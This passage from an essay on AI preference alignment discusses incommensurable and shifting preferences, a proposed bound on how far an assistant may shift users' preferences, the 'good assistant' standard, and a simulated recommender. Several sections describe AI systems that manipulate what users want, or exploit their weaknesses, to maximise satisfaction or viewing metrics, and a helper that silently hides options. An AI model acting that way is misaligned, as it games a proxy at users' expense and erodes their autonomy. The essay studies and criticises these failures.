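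Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Neither option may seem better, yet they aren't equally good either. If they were, adding $100 to one option should be enough to make it the better choice, and for most people it wouldn't be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which found that people have such gaps in their preferences. A helper that gives every option a score can't represent a gap, so it will steer people towards one option before they have formed a view.

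Preferences also change. If a man stops wanting a car because he learns that it breaks down, a helper can serve what he would want with full information. But he may take up driving as a hobby and come to love cars he used to find vulgar, and his new tastes are no better informed than his old ones. Someone else may learn to want little because they have never had much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in these last two cases, a helper can't use full information to decide which preferences to serve. Averaging a person's past, present and future preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because the helper would have to decide how much weight each deserves.

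### Preferences that the helper helps to build

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and say it is unclear which layer a helper should treat as authoritative. A man buying a car, for example, may want the thrill of driving it home, a reliable way to get to work, to see himself as successful, and security for his family. They also argue that people construct their preferences as they interact with the world, including with the helper.

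Some of their evidence comes from studies showing that after a choice, people often come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their initial preferences were weak. So if the man hardly cares which car he gets and a helper recommends the expensive one, he may later be sincerely glad that he bought it. But he might have been just as glad of the plain one, so his satisfaction isn't good evidence that the helper discovered what he wanted.

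An AI system that talks to someone every day could influence them far more than this. Kanwal and Tran worry that a system judged by whether it satisfies people could succeed by changing what they want. They propose five limits on how it may do so:

- It should not set people's layers of preference against one another, for example by encouraging a man to earn money for his family in a way that keeps him from them.
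- People should be able to look back on what happened and endorse it.
- There should be a limit on how far the system shifts their preferences.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The limit on shifting preferences compares people who use the system with what they would have been like otherwise:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

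Here $\theta_t$ is a person's preferences at time *t*. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average outcome when the system follows its policy π, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}$ is the average under some baseline policy, and *d* measures the distance between the two averages. *B* limits the total of these distances over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at any one time.

Suppose the man's interest in status would stay at 5 out of 10 if he were left alone, but rises to 5.5, 6 and 7 over three months with an assistant. The distances from 5 are 0.5, 1 and 2, totaling 3.5. If *B* is 3 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 1.5, the assistant breaks both limits in the third month. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so the assistant could shift his interest by 1.5 in the first month without breaking that limit.

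Looking back would not protect the man enough, because an assistant that made him obsessed with status could easily get him to endorse the expensive car afterwards. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but someone has to choose the baseline. Comparing him with a man who has no assistant makes sense if he was doing well before, but less sense if he was an addict, whom a good helper ought to change. Kanwal and Tran admit this and present their framework as a starting point that leaves open how to measure most of its parts.

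A stricter rule would allow a system to act only if the result were at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often mean doing nothing. For example, a helper couldn't talk the man out of the expensive car if he might one day become a car enthusiast who regretted not buying it.

### Serving as a good assistant

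Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards for its role that the people it affects should agree on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over a passing request, and lets those values change without manipulating the person. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help someone cause harm.

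They argue that developers already do something like this, even if they describe it differently. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and their own tastes are supposed to matter less. A good assistant would tell the car buyer that the cheaper seats are just as comfortable, ask what else he cares about, and leave the decision to him.

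One reply is that a single objective works well enough for many choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people will usually trade off their values in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and buying a car may be similar. People's broader preferences can also be stable when their preferences between particular options are not settled. The man may have no fixed preference between two cars but still firmly prefer not to go bankrupt. Kanwal and Tran themselves cite research which found that people in many cultures organise their values around a small set of themes, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

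A more serious reply is that a good assistant still has to infer what people want. It can't respect the man's values without some idea of which of his choices express them and which are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and they hope to make this easier by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a decision after long thought counts for more than a hasty one. They suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it would do so by adding an assumption about how people choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann already say an observer needs. Long thought also doesn't guarantee that a choice reflects a person's values, since a man can spend months carefully planning how to impress people he doesn't like.

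The idea of a good assistant is therefore more useful for deciding how a helper should behave when unsure than for explaining what is good for the man. It is still valuable, since a helper will often be unsure.

### What each error costs

A helper can err by treating a real want as a mistake and "correcting" it, or by inferring a want from a mistake and serving it.

If the man does value being admired and the helper leaves expensive cars off its list without telling him, he loses something he wanted, and someone else has decided how he lives. He may never find out, and the helper won't either, because it will see only that he bought one of the cars it showed him.

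Gorman and Armstrong studied the opposite error in a simulation of a video recommender. Each user has five numbers for tastes and five for weaknesses, such as being easily hooked by cliffhangers, and each video has ten matching numbers. The probability that a user watches a whole video is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is its distance from their weaknesses. Watching a video is worth $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$ to the user, where zero is the value of whatever else they would have done. Only tastes affect this value, but weaknesses affect the choice just as strongly. Here are two invented videos:

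| Video | $\Delta_R^2$ | $\Delta_p^2$ | Chance of watching | Value if watched | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre, with well-chosen tricks | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |
| Enjoyable, with few tricks | 0.03 | 0.70 | 48% | +7 | +3.4 |

A recommender designed to get people to finish videos will recommend a mediocre video over a better one. One simulation covered 150 users and offered 1,000 new videos a day. When a recommender with complete information about its users was optimized to get videos watched, users watched its picks about 77 percent of the time but ended up worse off by about 2.4 units on average. When a recommender chose the video each user would like best, users watched only 46 percent of the time but ended up better off by about 3 units. A company that compared the two by viewing figures would therefore keep the one that left users worse off.

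The harm a recommender did also depended on the information it started with. Of those built to maximise viewing, the one given only people's tastes did the least harm, but it did more as it learned their weaknesses. The one given only their weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could, and became less harmful as it learned what people liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and work out their values from their behaviour. Methods that learn goals and errors together therefore carry a risk, since a company could use the same model of someone's errors to exploit them.

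The simulation shows how a recommendation can be both popular and harmful, but not how often this happens. It has no real users, and Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were tastes and which were weaknesses. With the car, the difficulty is deciding whether status is a taste or a weakness. The simulated users also stay the same, whereas real people may change. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that keeps offering short, exciting videos until people lose patience for longer ones. By then, they would appear from the data to want short videos.

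How a helper should act depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose that wrongly overriding the man's interest in status would do him 10 units of harm, and wrongly serving it would do him 5. If the helper thinks there is an even chance that he would endorse the motive, overriding it does 5 units of harm on average and serving it does 2.5. Overriding is better only if the chance that he would endorse it is below one in three. But if a frank conversation would settle the matter at the expense of 1 unit of harm in lost time and embarrassment, a helper who sees an even chance should have the conversation first.

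He can also sell the car if he regrets it. A career or a marriage is much harder to undo, and an assistant with millions of users could make the same error with all of them. In those cases, a helper has more reason to ask people what they want and less reason to act on its own theory.
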